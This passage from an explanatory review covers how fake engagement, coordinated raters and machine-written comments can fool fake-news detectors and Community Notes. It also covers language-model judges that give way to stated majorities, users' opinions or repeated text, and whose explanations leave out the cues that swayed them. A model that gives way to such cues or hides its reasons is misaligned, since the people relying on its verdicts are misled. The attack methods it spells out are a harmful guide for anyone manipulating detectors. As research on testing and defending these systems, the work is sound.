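In these tests, the language, subject and size of the discussions changed along with the platform. The average story had 52 posts in the general Twitter dataset and 1,015 in the Twitter COVID-19 dataset. On Weibo, the average was 420 for general news and 67 for COVID-19. Discussion size can evidently differ as much between two collections from the same platform as between platforms. To measure the effect of the platform itself, researchers would need to follow the same stories on both platforms, in the same language and over the same period.

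### Language models and news after their training

A language model may do well on an old claim because the outcome was in its training data, which can't be the case for events after its training. Simple comparisons of accuracy on old and new claims give conflicting results about how much this matters. In *RealFactBench* (2025), GPT-4o's accuracy was 70% on claims from before 2024 and 49% on claims from 2025 onwards. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), the same model scored 73% on claims from before its training cut-off and 80% on later ones.

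Such comparisons do not isolate the effect of date, because the newer claims also differ from the older ones in subject and difficulty. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) avoids this by testing the same claims twice, once as written and once with the names hidden. Hiding the names should make it harder for a model to use memorized information about what happened.

Accuracy fell by only 3.2 points, to 67.8%, but a program that always answered "refuted" would have done just as well, because 67.9% of the 2,554 claims were false. The models had almost stopped identifying true claims. One of them, phi-4, correctly identified 27.7% of the true claims with the names visible and 3.9% with them hidden.

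Hiding names also makes a claim vaguer, which could explain the result without memory playing a role. The researchers therefore ran the same test on GPT-2-XL, whose training data ended in 2017, before 97.5% of the claims. It identified more of the true claims when the names were hidden. This suggests that the newer models had relied on memory, though the comparison is imperfect because GPT-2-XL is much weaker.

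A model can instead judge recent news from evidence that it receives with the claim. In *LiveFact*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this with 4,392 claims about 737 news events from November 2025. A language model wrote the claims, and people checked them. The researchers gave each tested model the evidence available three days before the event's headline date, on that date or three days after. If the evidence did not settle the claim, the correct answer was "ambiguous".

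| Model | Macro F1, three days before | On the day | Three days after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 64.2 | 78.3 | 79.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.7 | 79.7 | 82.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 54.5 | 79.6 | 81.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33.5 | 62.3 | 63.9 |

GPT-5.2's training data ended in August 2025, so its scores show that a model can judge later events fairly well when it has relevant evidence. Models had more trouble recognising when the evidence was insufficient. Three days before the headline date, "ambiguous" was the right answer for 84% of the claims, and none of the 18 models that Xu and colleagues tested was as accurate as always giving that answer. Llama 3.3 70B was right only 24% of the time, because it kept calling claims real or fake.

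Companies have released stronger models since then. LiveFact's claims may also be easier to check than those that circulate online. A model wrote them with access to all the collected evidence, and the researchers gave that evidence to the models they tested. A fact-checking system would have to find the evidence itself while the story was still developing.

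## Attacks through fake engagement, simulated and real

The tests so far used records of people who were not trying to fool a detector. But anyone who can share, like or comment on a post can change the data that a social-signal detector uses. In an evasion attack, an attacker changes a trained detector's input so that the detector gives the wrong answer. Fake engagement can do this without any change to the post's text.

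In the earlier co-engagement graph, the vote labelled article 3 false because two users had shared it along with article 1, which is false, and only one had shared it along with article 2, which is true. Now suppose that two more accounts, both with a record of sharing article 2, also share article 3. The link weights become

- articles 1 and 3: (1 × 1) + (1 × 1) + (0 × 1) + (0 × 1) + (0 × 1) = 2
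- articles 2 and 3: (0 × 1) + (0 × 1) + (1 × 1) + (1 × 1) + (1 × 1) = 3

The vote flips, and article 3 now counts as true by three to two. Adjusting for popularity as before gives weights of 0.32 and 0.39, which narrows the margin but doesn't prevent the flip.

This is a direct attack, because the new accounts share the target article itself. An indirect attack changes the apparent record of accounts that have already shared it. If the two users who shared articles 1 and 3 later shared article 2 as well, the weights would again be 2 and 3, even though no new users had shared article 3.

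Popular articles are harder to flip this way. If article 3 had a link of weight 200 to the false article and 100 to the true one, the attacker would need 101 more shares instead of two.

### Simulated accounts against graph neural networks

Wang, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Fake News Detectors via Manipulating News Social Engagement*, ran the first test of this kind on GNNs that detect fake news. Their PolitiFact network had 581 posts, 276,277 users and over a million shares. The simulated attacker controlled three kinds of account:

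- 100 bots, which could each add one share
- 50 part-automated accounts, which could each add three
- 20 paid workers, which could each add five

The researchers chose real accounts from the data to play these roles. Each bot had shared only one post, each part-automated account more than 10, and each paid worker more than 20, all of them true. A program learned by trial and error which posts each account should share. It gained a point when a copy of the detector misclassified the target and lost a point when the copy classified it correctly.

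The main tests used indirect attacks, which a platform is less likely to notice. On false PolitiFact posts, GCN misclassified 92% of the targets after the attack, GAT 33% and GraphSAGE 28%. When the accounts shared posts at random, the figures were 45%, 14% and 13%. (The paper also gives percentage improvements, but it divides by the higher rate for PolitiFact and the lower one for GossipCop.)

These rates probably include errors that the detectors were already making. Wang and colleagues counted every target that a detector misclassified after the attack, even if the detector had also misclassified it before. GAT's accuracy on PolitiFact was 86% without any attack, so it was already wrong about 14% of the time, the same as its rate with random links. The attack may therefore have added about 19 points to GAT's error rate. This is an estimate, because the 86% covers true posts as well as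 false ones.

An attacker could also try to make a true post look false, perhaps to get a platform to remove it. GCN misclassified 89% of true GossipCop posts after the attack, compared with 22% with random links.

Posts with many sharers were much harder to flip. In a test with only paid workers, GCN misclassified 30% of false PolitiFact posts with fewer than ten sharers but 6% of those with at least 100. The rate fell from 16% to 3% for GAT and from 21% to 3% for GraphSAGE. Part of this difference may come from ordinary errors, since a detector has less data to use when few people have shared a post. Every post starts with few sharers, and catching a false one would do the most good at that stage.

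On posts with few sharers, the direct attack in the three-article example succeeded much more often than the indirect attack against GAT, but less often against GCN and GraphSAGE. A GNN transforms and combines the features of a node's neighbours, so an extra link to a respectable account doesn't necessarily make the network more likely to classify a post as true.

### The same attack with different results

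*Robustness Evaluation of Graph-based News Detection Using Network Structural Information* (Zeng, Peng and Li, 2025) presents a stronger attack called SI2AF. It first divides the network into communities of closely connected accounts and posts. The simulated accounts can then share the false target post or other posts, true or false, from the same community. Sharing the other false posts gives the program more feedback to learn from, because their scores can change even when the target's verdict does not.

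Zeng and colleagues also reran the 2023 attack with the same datasets and number of accounts. The table shows the percentage of false posts each detector misclassified.

| Dataset and detector | Random links, 2023 | 2023 attack, original | 2023 attack, rerun | SI2AF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact, GCN | 45% | 92% | 21% | 31% |
| PolitiFact, GAT | 14% | 33% | 30% | 41% |
| PolitiFact, GraphSAGE | 13% | 28% | 35% | 41% |
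| GossipCop, GCN | 28% | 64% | 78% | 87% |
| GossipCop, GAT | 6% | 21% | 80% | 90% |
| GossipCop, GraphSAGE | 25% | 36% | 13% | 21% |

SI2AF beat the rerun of the 2023 attack in every row, but the rerun's results often differ from the original's by more than SI2AF's margin. On PolitiFact, GCN looked by far the weakest detector in the first study and the strongest of these three in the second. Random links fooled it 45% of the time in the first study and 9% in the second. Each team trained its own detectors, and GCN's normal accuracy on GossipCop was 83% in one study and 94% in the other. These details evidently affect the results a great deal, so neither 92% nor 21% is a dependable measure of how vulnerable GCN is.

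The second study also weakens the finding that popular posts are safe. SI2AF's attacks on GraphSAGE succeeded for 44% of the false posts in PolitiFact that had fewer than ten sharers and 35% of those with at least 100.

### Planted comments

Detectors that read replies can also be attacked with machine-written comments. Le, Wang and Lee (2020), in *MALCOM*, trained a program to write comments that looked ordinary, stayed on topic and pushed a detector towards a chosen verdict. For an article about why Hollywood no longer cast Renée Zellweger, it wrote "why do we need to ruin this season".

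The researchers developed the comments against one detector and tested them on five others, including dEFEND. The success rate averaged about 90%, counting only articles that the detector would otherwise have classified correctly. This measure seems stricter than the one in the GNN studies.

But the results also include a baseline that averages 54%. This is presumably how often the detectors gave the attacker's chosen verdict without an attack, because some articles were in fact true when the attacker wanted "true". If so, more than half of the reported successes would have occurred without a planted comment.

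| Comment added | GossipCop | PHEME |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 54% | 54% |
| A real comment copied from a similar article with the chosen label | 72% | 75% |
| A comment written by MALCOM | 92% | 86% |

Copying a real comment accounted for roughly half of the increase, which suggests that the detectors relied heavily on a few words. The detectors were also only 61% to 78% accurate, and the attack was easier because each article was new and had no other comments. In a separate test on GossipCop articles with up to 20 comments, MALCOM still succeeded at least 80% of the time when it could plant two comments for every five real ones.

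Tong, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *CogniDir*, used newer language models to write comments that distorted facts, confused the argument or appealed to emotion. On posts from Weibo, dEFEND's F1 score fell from 0.90 to 0.73, and the score of Qwen2.5-32B, a language model that judged the posts by itself, fell from 0.83 to 0.28. Emotional comments hurt the team's own detector most, and distorted facts hurt it least.

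That detector's reported "attack success rate" rose from 14.5% with no planted comments to 28.7% with three. The 14.5% must be ordinary errors, so the planted comments added about 14 points.

### Advantages that a real attacker would lack

In the GNN studies, the attacker could see the whole network, including every share and the features and labels of the posts. Wang and colleagues argue that this is realistic because social-media data are public. Their argument was more plausible when researchers could download Twitter data in bulk. A platform can also hide who shared or liked a post, as Facebook partly did.

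The attacker in the 2023 study also knew which type of GNN the detector used, though not its weights. SI2AF doesn't need the weights either, but it learns from the detector's outputs, which a platform would not normally publish. An outsider might learn something by watching which posts received labels, but only slowly and from few examples.

The simulated attacker also got its accounts for free. The most useful accounts had shared more than 20 true posts and no false ones, and an indirect attack needs accounts that have already shared the target post. In the simulations, no platform suspended these accounts for suspicious behavior, and genuine users did nothing during the attack. On a real platform, genuine users would keep sharing the post and could dilute the fake engagement.

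On the other hand, a large operation could control far more than the 170 accounts in the PolitiFact simulations, although in both studies the benefit of extra accounts levelled off. The attacks also targeted detectors that stayed the same, whereas a platform could retrain its detector, and the attacker would have to start learning again.

### Coordinated accounts on real platforms

Minici, Luceri and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Coordinated Cross-Platform Information Operations*, found a coordinated network of accounts on X that shared the same links before the 2024 American presidential election. The links led to several news sites and a YouTube channel, and the news sites also linked to the channel and to accounts on X.

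Global Witness, a campaign group, looked for bots on X before the British election of the same year. It suspected accounts that showed at least three warning signs of automation, including tweeting practically all the time. Its staff then checked each account manually and dropped any that seemed to be run by a real person. The hashtag #labourlosing was one of the two most popular among accounts on an early shortlist of possible bots.

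These accounts were probably trying to reach readers, and neither investigation shows that they fooled a detector. Such coordination could even help a detector, because accounts that share one false story after another create strong links between false articles in a co-engagement graph. To evade the detector, an attacker would have to mix in true stories, as the simulated accounts did.

### Voting down corrections

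The best evidence of real manipulation concerns Community Notes. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* reports that five accounts worked together during the 2024 British election to remove notes from 84 tweets by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and other Conservative accounts. They voted down 97% of the corrective notes on those tweets. They also wrote notes saying no correction was needed, sometimes in identical words. Two of the accounts were active almost exclusively during the election.

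Indicator found that an unusually high share of the targeted notes lost their "helpful" status. It could not establish who ran the accounts, and noted that their arguments were sometimes right and their efforts sometimes failed. The voting pattern is good evidence of coordination, but weaker evidence that these five accounts caused the notes to disappear. Notes on politicians' tweets during an election attract partisan raters anyway, so many other people could have voted the same way.

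However, five accounts could matter if a note was only just above the threshold. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* simulated 1.84 million ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters and ran X's open-source algorithm on them. The researchers had set each note's true helpfulness themselves, so they could count the algorithm's mistakes.

When bad raters targeted helpful notes from one side, they had to make up about 20% of all raters to keep every such note hidden. Notes from the other side were hardly affected. When raters were polarised, or mostly chose notes from one side, as few as 5% bad raters could hide nine out of ten targeted notes.

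The simulated bad raters were spread over thousands of notes. The average simulated note had 92 ratings, so 5% to 20% of them would be roughly five to 18 hostile ratings per note. A small group that concentrates on a few dozen tweets could reach the lower end of that range, even though 5% of all raters on X would be tens of thousands of people.

The algorithm filters out raters who often disagree with a note's provisional status. This should catch raters who vote down helpful notes, and in the simulations it worked well while they were rare. Once about 12% of raters voted down every helpful note they saw, their votes changed the provisional statuses. Their ratings then agreed with those statuses, so the filter stopped removing them.

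Even under favourable conditions and with no bad raters, the algorithm hid roughly 30% to 40% of helpful notes. It hid only 1.3% in a test where every rater rated every note, so much of the problem seems to come from having too few ratings.

### Creating false agreement

A group might instead want X to display a bad note. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) examined this risk in *Gaming Consensus*. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes at X.

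The bridging algorithm infers viewpoints from past ratings, so a group could rate notes in ways that make its accounts appear to disagree, then have them all approve the same note. The algorithm would treat this as agreement across a political divide. In a simulation, 100 such accounts received viewpoint scores from about −0.4 to 0.4.

The researchers then took real notes less than two weeks old and calculated how many extra ratings each would need to reach the 0.40 threshold. The table shows the share that needed fewer than ten.

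| Notes with a score below | Fake viewpoints from −0.4 to 0.4 | Fake viewpoints from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (the "not helpful" threshold) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.13 (the lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (the lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (all notes short of "helpful") | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The attack therefore works mainly on notes that already have some support, while notes that raters have clearly rejected are safe from a small group. The paper's headline figure of 10.7% assumes a wider range of viewpoints than the fake accounts reached in the simulation, so 7.0% is probably the better estimate for the lower half.

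Selvam and colleagues also found a flaw in the formula that occasionally lets a "not helpful" rating raise a note's score. If the raters' own values stay fixed, the model in effect fits a straight line to their ratings, with viewpoint on the horizontal axis. The note term depends on the line's height at viewpoint 0. Suppose all the existing raters are near −0.5 and approve the note. A disapproving rater at −1 pulls down the left end of the line, which makes the line steeper and raises it at 0.

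The calculations cover only the core formula and leave out X's other safeguards. They also assume that nobody else rates the note during the attack. In practice, a bad note that X displays would attract more ratings and might soon lose its status.

### Checking accounts and looking for coordination

X requires contributors to verify a phone number, which makes fake accounts more expensive but not by much. Selvam and colleagues estimate the cost of an attack on one note as

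C = c_m + (n_v × n_a × c_a) + (n_v × c_v)

where c_m is the cost of preparing the attack, n_v is the number of ratings needed, n_a is the number of accounts needed for each rating, c_a is the cost of an account and c_v is the cost of casting a rating. Preparation costs almost nothing because X publishes its code and data. With ten ratings, one account per rating, $3 a month for each phone number and $0.05 for each rating, the total is $30.50.

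Stricter vetting would raise c_a, but it would also exclude some legitimate contributors and may miss the accounts that do the most damage. In the GNN simulations, paid workers with spotless records did more damage than the same number of bots, so Wang and colleagues advise platforms to watch accounts that look good as closely as those that look automated. The survey *Graph-based Fake Account Detection* (2025) also describes an attack on detection software in which adding one fake account beside another in the network helps both escape detection.

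Anomaly detection looks for suspicious patterns across many accounts. X checks for groups whose ratings are unusually similar and can drop their ratings or recalculate a note's score without them. It also recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. These checks should work best against accounts that act together repeatedly, as the five in Britain did. A group that attacked a single note would leave much less of a pattern.

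Another possible warning sign is a sudden drop in the share of notes displayed from one side. In the simulations of coordinated voting, this share fell from about 20% to 1% for the targeted side. However, X would have to know which side each note was on, and the algorithm's estimates of each note's side became less accurate during an attack.

### Making each fake rating count for less

X has also added a defence that doesn't require it to identify anyone. Some people choose to rate a particular note, and others rate it because X asked them to. X now recalculates each note's score using only the ratings it asked for, and doesn't display the note if this score differs too much from the usual one.

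An attacker can't choose whom X will ask. If X asked 1% of contributors about each note, the attacker would need about 100 accounts for every rating that counted, and the estimated cost would rise from $30.50 to about $3,000. This figure comes from the cost model, not from attacks on the live system. The attacker could reuse the accounts on other notes, which would reduce the cost of each attack but make the group easier to detect.

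This check can only stop a note from being displayed, so it would not have helped the notes that the British group voted down. To address that problem, *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) proposes publishing a note if the evidence from its raters is at least as strong as that for several notes X has already published. The comparison uses eight measures, including the support and opposition on each side. The note must also pass after the software adds one imaginary hostile rating of maximum strength.

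The rule therefore guarantees that one more hostile rating can't make the note fail the basic test, provided the software's estimates of the raters stay fixed, but five more might. X could require a larger margin, but fewer notes would then qualify. The guarantee also covers only hostile ratings. The rule still relies on past ratings to infer which side a rater is on, so false agreement could presumably get a bad note through.

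Laprevotte tested the rule on 857,256 past notes. It would have published 75.4% of the notes that X had displayed, along with 35,945 that X had not. Raters X had asked for an opinion found the additional notes about as helpful as those that only X's system published. Nobody has tried the rule on a live platform, where people could adapt to it.

### Filtering comments and retraining detectors

Le and colleagues tested a filter that removed comments with more than one suspicious word or with little connection to the article. It stopped many cruder attacks, which relied on misspellings, but most of MALCOM's comments got through. The spelling check also flagged about a third of the real comments in the test. People asked to pick the machine-written comment from a pair were right 54% of the time, not significantly better than guessing.

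Robust training adds examples of attacks to the training data. Tong and colleagues did this with planted comments. After each round, their system, CogniDir, measured which kind of comment misled the detector most and used more of that kind in the next round. The table shows F1 scores on one of the Weibo datasets. The other detectors also received robust training.

| Detector | Original comments | Planted comments | Planted comments, after robust training |
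|---|---|---|---|
| dEFEND | 0.902 | 0.727 | 0.745 |
| GenFEND | 0.915 | 0.578 | 0.867 |
| ARG | 0.884 | 0.619 | 0.820 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.831 | 0.282 | 0.716 |
| CogniDir | 0.955 | 0.792 | 0.945 |

CogniDir recovered almost completely, while dEFEND hardly improved. But the same three language models wrote the planted comments for both training and testing. The study did not fully test comments from other models or prompts, which a real attacker could use.

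Retraining against fake shares was less successful. Zeng and colleagues added the shares generated by SI2AF to the network, retrained the detectors and attacked them again. The attack still lowered the detectors' average estimate of the probability that a false post was fake, but the drop was 41.54% smaller than before. The paper reports this as an improvement in robustness, but it does not measure accuracy.

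The remaining effect was large. For false GossipCop posts, GAT's average estimated probability that they were false was 93% before any attack and 56% when SI2AF attacked the retrained detector. GAT could average 56% and still miss many false posts. For example, it would miss three out of ten if it gave seven posts a probability of 80% and three a probability of zero.

### Using several detectors

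Wang and colleagues found no GNN that resisted every attack, so they recommend using several different models. This is sensible because a change that fools one model may not fool another. On GossipCop, SI2AF succeeded 90% of the time against GAT but only 21% against GraphSAGE. But these figures don't show how well a combination would work, because the attack learned from one detector at a time. Testing a combination would require applying the same fake shares to all the detectors, or letting the attacker learn from their combined verdict.

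MALCOM tested whether attacks carry over between detectors, and comments written to fool one usually fooled the other five. Those detectors differed in design, but all used comments. A combination of detectors would probably be harder to fool if they used different kinds of information. It could include an evidence-based checker, since fake shares don't alter a government table or a newspaper archive, although planted posts could still turn up in the checker's web searches.

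## Experiments on how popularity cues sway people and language models

Fake likes can mislead people directly, as well as by distorting a detector's results. If readers take a high count as a sign that a post is true, some of them will like or share it, and their genuine reactions then enter the data that social-signal detectors use. People who rate Community Notes may see the same counts on the posts that the notes address. A language model that checks a claim against web pages may also receive like counts in the retrieved text.

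Copying makes engagement weaker evidence that a post is true. Suppose a reader who judges alone is 1.5 times as likely to like a true post as a false one. If ten people read a post independently and all like it, that outcome is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times as likely for a true post as for a false one. If the last nine copied the first, the ratio is only 1.5, although the post still shows ten likes.

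### A game with random engagement counts

Avram, Micallef and colleagues (2020), in *Exposure to social engagement metrics increases vulnerability to misinformation*, studied displayed counts with Fakey, an online game that imitates a social-media feed. Each round had ten current articles, five from mainstream outlets and five from sources that news and fact-checking organisations had flagged as unreliable. Players could like, share, fact-check or skip each article. They earned points for liking or sharing the mainstream articles and for fact-checking the others. ("Fact-checking" here meant pressing a button to signal distrust.)

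The game showed one number beside each article for likes and shares combined. It drew this number at random, up to one million, so the number contained no information about the article.

About 8,600 people played between May 2018 and November 2019. The higher the number, the more often they liked or shared an article and the less often they fact-checked it. For unreliable sources, the rank correlations were 0.97 for liking or sharing and −0.97 for fact-checking. For mainstream sources, they were 0.66 and −0.62.

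These very high correlations come from average rates for groups of articles with similar counts. They show how steadily the rates changed, not how much. For example, a sharing rate that rose from 10% to 11% to 12% would give a perfect correlation of 1. The researchers also compared individual players' rates for low, medium and high counts, and found statistically significant differences for both kinds of source. Players were still more likely to fact-check an unreliable article than to like or share it.

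Avram and colleagues acknowledge that the game may have made players more suspicious than they would be on a real platform, but see no reason why this would change the influence of the counts. This is debatable, because the game rewarded players for guessing which kind of source an article came from, and a player looking for clues may pay more attention to a number than someone scrolling through a feed.

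### Likes, comments and bot-written articles

A high number of likes doesn't always encourage approval. In *Reading, Commenting and Sharing of Fake News* (2022), Molina, Wang and colleagues had 171 Americans browse an imitation of Facebook for five minutes. Each person saw eight stories, and for each one the software randomly chose the real or the false version, a high or low number of likes, and a byline crediting either a staff writer or a bot called "Automated Insights". Participants could read, like, comment or share, but could not see what others did.

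People were more likely to like real articles and to comment on false ones. They also commented more on an article credited to a bot when it had few likes. A second study of the reasons, with 284 people, linked curiosity to reading real news and found that a high number of likes could make people uneasy, which encouraged them to comment on false news.

A detector that treats all engagement as approval would misread such comments. But the results come from only eight stories, and the researchers edited the false versions to look typically false, for example by using less professional images and leaving out the dateline. Some participants may have reacted to those features rather than to the false claims.

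### Later experiments with little or no effect

Two larger experiments in 2025 found that displaying engagement figures had no significant effect on trust. In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025) asked 1,000 people to rate how accurate 21 political headlines were and how likely they would be to share them. Each headline appeared at random with either no engagement figures or low, medium or high numbers of likes, shares and comments.

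There were enough ratings to detect quite a small effect. The published statistics imply that engagement level accounted for about 0.02% of the variation in accuracy ratings and 0.03% in sharing ratings. ChatGPT's verdicts on the headlines, which some participants saw, accounted for roughly a third of the variation in accuracy ratings by a similar measure. However, ChatGPT did not assign its verdicts at random, so some of that third may reflect how plausible the headlines themselves were.

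In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 Reddit users screenshots of r/popular, the feed that logged-out visitors see. Participants looked at ten posts at a time and picked one to three to read. The researchers moved the same posts to different positions and hid the upvote and comment counts in some screenshots.

The counts made no significant difference to which posts people picked or how trustworthy they found them. Position affected what people picked, but not their trust. Moving a post from the top of the feed to between sixth and tenth place cut its odds of selection by about 40%. A post with a 30% chance of being picked at the top would have about a 20% chance in the lower position. Participants rarely gave position as a reason for their choices.

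Likes could influence even people who never look at the number, because feeds commonly use engagement to rank posts. A burst of fake upvotes could move a post up the page and bring it more readers, whose reactions would then raise the count further.

The experiments measured different things, so the 2025 results don't refute the Fakey result. Fakey recorded quick actions and analyzed unreliable and mainstream sources separately, whereas Hoq and colleagues asked for considered ratings and tested the effect of engagement on all the headlines together. Hoq and colleagues suggest that engagement counts may seem arbitrary outside a familiar platform. In the Reddit experiment, every post had already reached a popular feed, so the counts may have done little to distinguish the posts.

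Counts may also affect what people read more than what they believe. *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection* (2026) models which of ten articles people clicked on, using each article's stance, rank and displayed engagement. Likes predicted clicks slightly better than shares, and adding the two together did not clearly improve the predictions.

No one rated Community Notes in any of these experiments, and it is still unknown whether a post's popularity changes how raters judge a note about it.

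### The missing experiment on language models

No published experiment appears to have tested whether changing only the like count shown beside a claim changes a language model's verdict on it. Researchers could easily run such an experiment by giving a model the same claim and evidence with 3, 3,000 or 3 million likes and comparing the verdicts. They would need to repeat each version because a model's verdict can change even when the input stays the same, as Pavlíček and colleagues found.

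Without such a test, predictions about the effect of like counts have to rely on experiments with related cues. Some of these experiments measured changes in a model's choices, though usually between only two answers.

### Stated majorities and user opinions

The cue most similar to a like count is a statement about what most people think. Researchers have tested such statements on language models that judge which of two answers is better. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) used a sentence saying that a certain percentage of people believed one answer was better.

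In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers falsely told language models acting as judges that most people favoured the wrong answer. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 4 to 11 percentage points across all four datasets of human preferences. Accuracy also fell a lot for DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its reasoning typically began with an independent assessment and then shifted towards the supposed majority.

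This is a measured effect on judgments, but a stated majority is a stronger cue than a like count. "Most people think answer B is correct" is direct testimony about the answer, whereas a post may get ten thousand likes only because people found it funny.

A model may also respond more to the wording than to the number. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) tested this by changing the stated share of people who preferred an answer to 0%. This greatly changed most models' choices, but not those of GPT-4 or Vicuna, an early open model. Vicuna may have ignored the figure and reacted to the phrase about what people believe, which a bare like count doesn't include.

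One user's opinion can be enough to lower a language model's accuracy. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), every model tested was most accurate when the user stated a correct opinion and least accurate when the user stated a wrong one. Larger models were better at keeping a correct answer under pressure. A user who asks a chatbot to check a post and adds "I think this is true" may therefore influence the verdict more than the post's likes do, though nobody seems to have compared the two.

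### Labels that explanations leave out

A cue is harder to notice if the model's explanation doesn't mention it. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge 100 pairs of answers to questions from Reddit and 100 pairs of short stories. They labelled each text with a supposed date or type of author, then swapped the labels and asked again.

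When the first Reddit answer was dated 2025 and the second 1950, GPT-4o chose the first 72% of the time. When the dates were swapped, this fell to 42%, so at least 30 of its 100 verdicts must have changed even though the text of the answers had not. For Gemini, swapping the dates made a difference of 16 points. Labelling one answer as an expert's and the other as from an unknown source made a difference of 18 points for GPT-4o. Some other differences were only 3 to 7 points, which could easily be chance with 100 pairs.

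None of the models' explanations mentioned a label; they cited qualities such as clarity and completeness. The prompt had asked for only a brief reason, so some omissions are unsurprising, but readers could not have told from the explanations what had changed the verdict. If like counts similarly affect a fact-checking model, its explanations may not reveal it either.

### Popular sources and repeated claims

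Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, come closer to fact-checking because their models had to choose between conflicting facts. They gave 13 open models two tables about an invented person, place or thing, which differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. Since the models could not know the answer and both versions were plausible, the source was the only useful basis for choosing.

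The researchers measured a model's preference for the source of version A as

P(A with sources shown) − P(A without sources)

where P is the probability that the model gives to version A. If naming the sources raises that probability from 50% to 65%, the preference is 15 percentage points. They tested every pair in both orders, because many models favour whichever table comes first or second.

Most models preferred government sources to newspapers, and both to individuals and social-media users. All the models also tended to choose the more popular of two similar sources. They favoured social-media accounts with at least 1,000 followers over those with fewer than 100, and newspapers with a large circulation over those with a small one. When the researchers relabelled the circulation figure as an article ID, the preference disappeared, so the models were not simply favouring the larger number.

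This is the best available evidence that a popularity figure can change which fact a model accepts. But followers and circulation measure a source's general audience rather than the reaction to one post, as likes do. Some of the preference for sources with larger audiences may also be reasonable, since an established newspaper may deserve more trust than a tiny one.

Schuster and colleagues then tested whether social-media users could outweigh a government source by agreeing with one another.

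| How the social-media version appeared | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Twice, credited to two different users | 33.9 points |
| Twice, credited to the same user both times | 30.0 points |
| Once, credited to two users | 6.2 points |

Repeating the text had a large effect even when only one person supported it, and was enough to make every model favour the social-media version. Adding a second supporter without repeating the text had much less effect. If this carries over to web searches, fifty copies of a false post could sway a fact-checking model more than one copy with fifty likes. Removing duplicates before the model reaches a verdict would then be a useful precaution, though paraphrases are harder to remove than exact copies.

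Telling the models to consider credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually did not restore their original preferences. Extra training worked better, and combining it with an instruction to assess the sources cut the effect of repetition on a small Gemma model by 78% in conflicts between government and social-media sources.

The 13 models date from 2024 and early 2025 and had to answer without reasoning step by step. A newer model given real evidence might put much less weight on popularity or repetition. It could also focus on whichever cue is most prominent. *SoulSeek* (2026), a study of search with a language model that uses social cues, found that models tended to amplify the strongest cue and neglect the balance among the others.

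### Predicting popularity from quality

Newer models do seem to predict that good corrections will be popular. In *No Note Is an Island*, Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) studied Weibo Annotations, where users write corrections and Weibo's staff review them. Human raters scored the notes for relevance, evidence, objectivity, helpfulness and fluency. The researchers compared these scores with each note's engagement (the sum of its likes, comments and reposts) on a logarithmic scale.

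Four language models predicted the quality and engagement of the same notes from their text. Among these notes, quality and engagement were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.006. The paper's headline figure, 0.068, is also close to zero.

| Model | Correlation between its quality and engagement predictions | Correlation between its engagement predictions and actual engagement |
|---|---|---|
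| GPT-6 Astra | 0.316 | 0.333 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.274 | 0.252 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.229 | −0.048 |
| Qwen3.6 | 0.085 | −0.172 |

Three of the models predicted a clear link that hardly existed in the real data. Qwen3.6 came closer to the true correlation, but its engagement predictions were the worst of the four. A smaller model that the researchers trained on Weibo notes predicted engagement far better, with a correlation of 0.789.

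The models predicted engagement without seeing any like counts, so the experiment can't show that likes change a verdict. A model that predicts high engagement for good notes might also rate popular notes as good, but that is an inference. A simpler explanation for the correlations is that each model based both predictions on the same text, so a clear, confident note could have raised both. The test set also over-represented corrections that Weibo had chosen to display, and the link between quality and engagement could differ among those it hadn't displayed.

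### Agents that see live counts

For *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?*, Peng, Tian and colleagues (2026) built a simulated Weibo with 558 accounts, all run by the same small Qwen model. Each account saw posts about the AI company DeepSeek with their current numbers of likes and reshares, and could read, like, repost or quote them. The researchers did not ask the model to judge whether the posts were true.

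The agents were much more likely to engage with posts that already had high counts. The strength of this pattern depended on how many posts an agent saw and on what the prompt described as typical behaviour.

The simulation does not establish that the agents copied one another. Its counts came from the agents' own earlier choices, whereas Fakey assigned counts at random. Because every agent used the same model, a post that attracted the first few would probably have attracted later ones even with the counts hidden.

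## Fact-checking systems in use on social platforms

X chooses posts for its own software to write notes about, partly based on engagement, but volunteers' ratings still decide which notes appear. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, used to rely on outside fact-checking organisations to review posts in the United States.

### Meta's switch to Community Notes

Meta ended its American fact-checking programme in 2025 and replaced it with its own version of Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the programme had led to "too much censorship", a claim that professional fact-checkers strongly dispute. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that Meta began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries in September 2026, as a step towards replacing professional fact-checkers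 there too. Meta's Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, has said that notes are not an adequate replacement.

Meta says that it now labels twice as many American posts a day as it did under its old fact-checking programme. But Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found that only 3.0% of the Instagram posts fact-checked since April 2025 by the American bureau of AFP, a news agency, had a Community Note. For posts on X that the bureau had checked, the figure was 20.5%.

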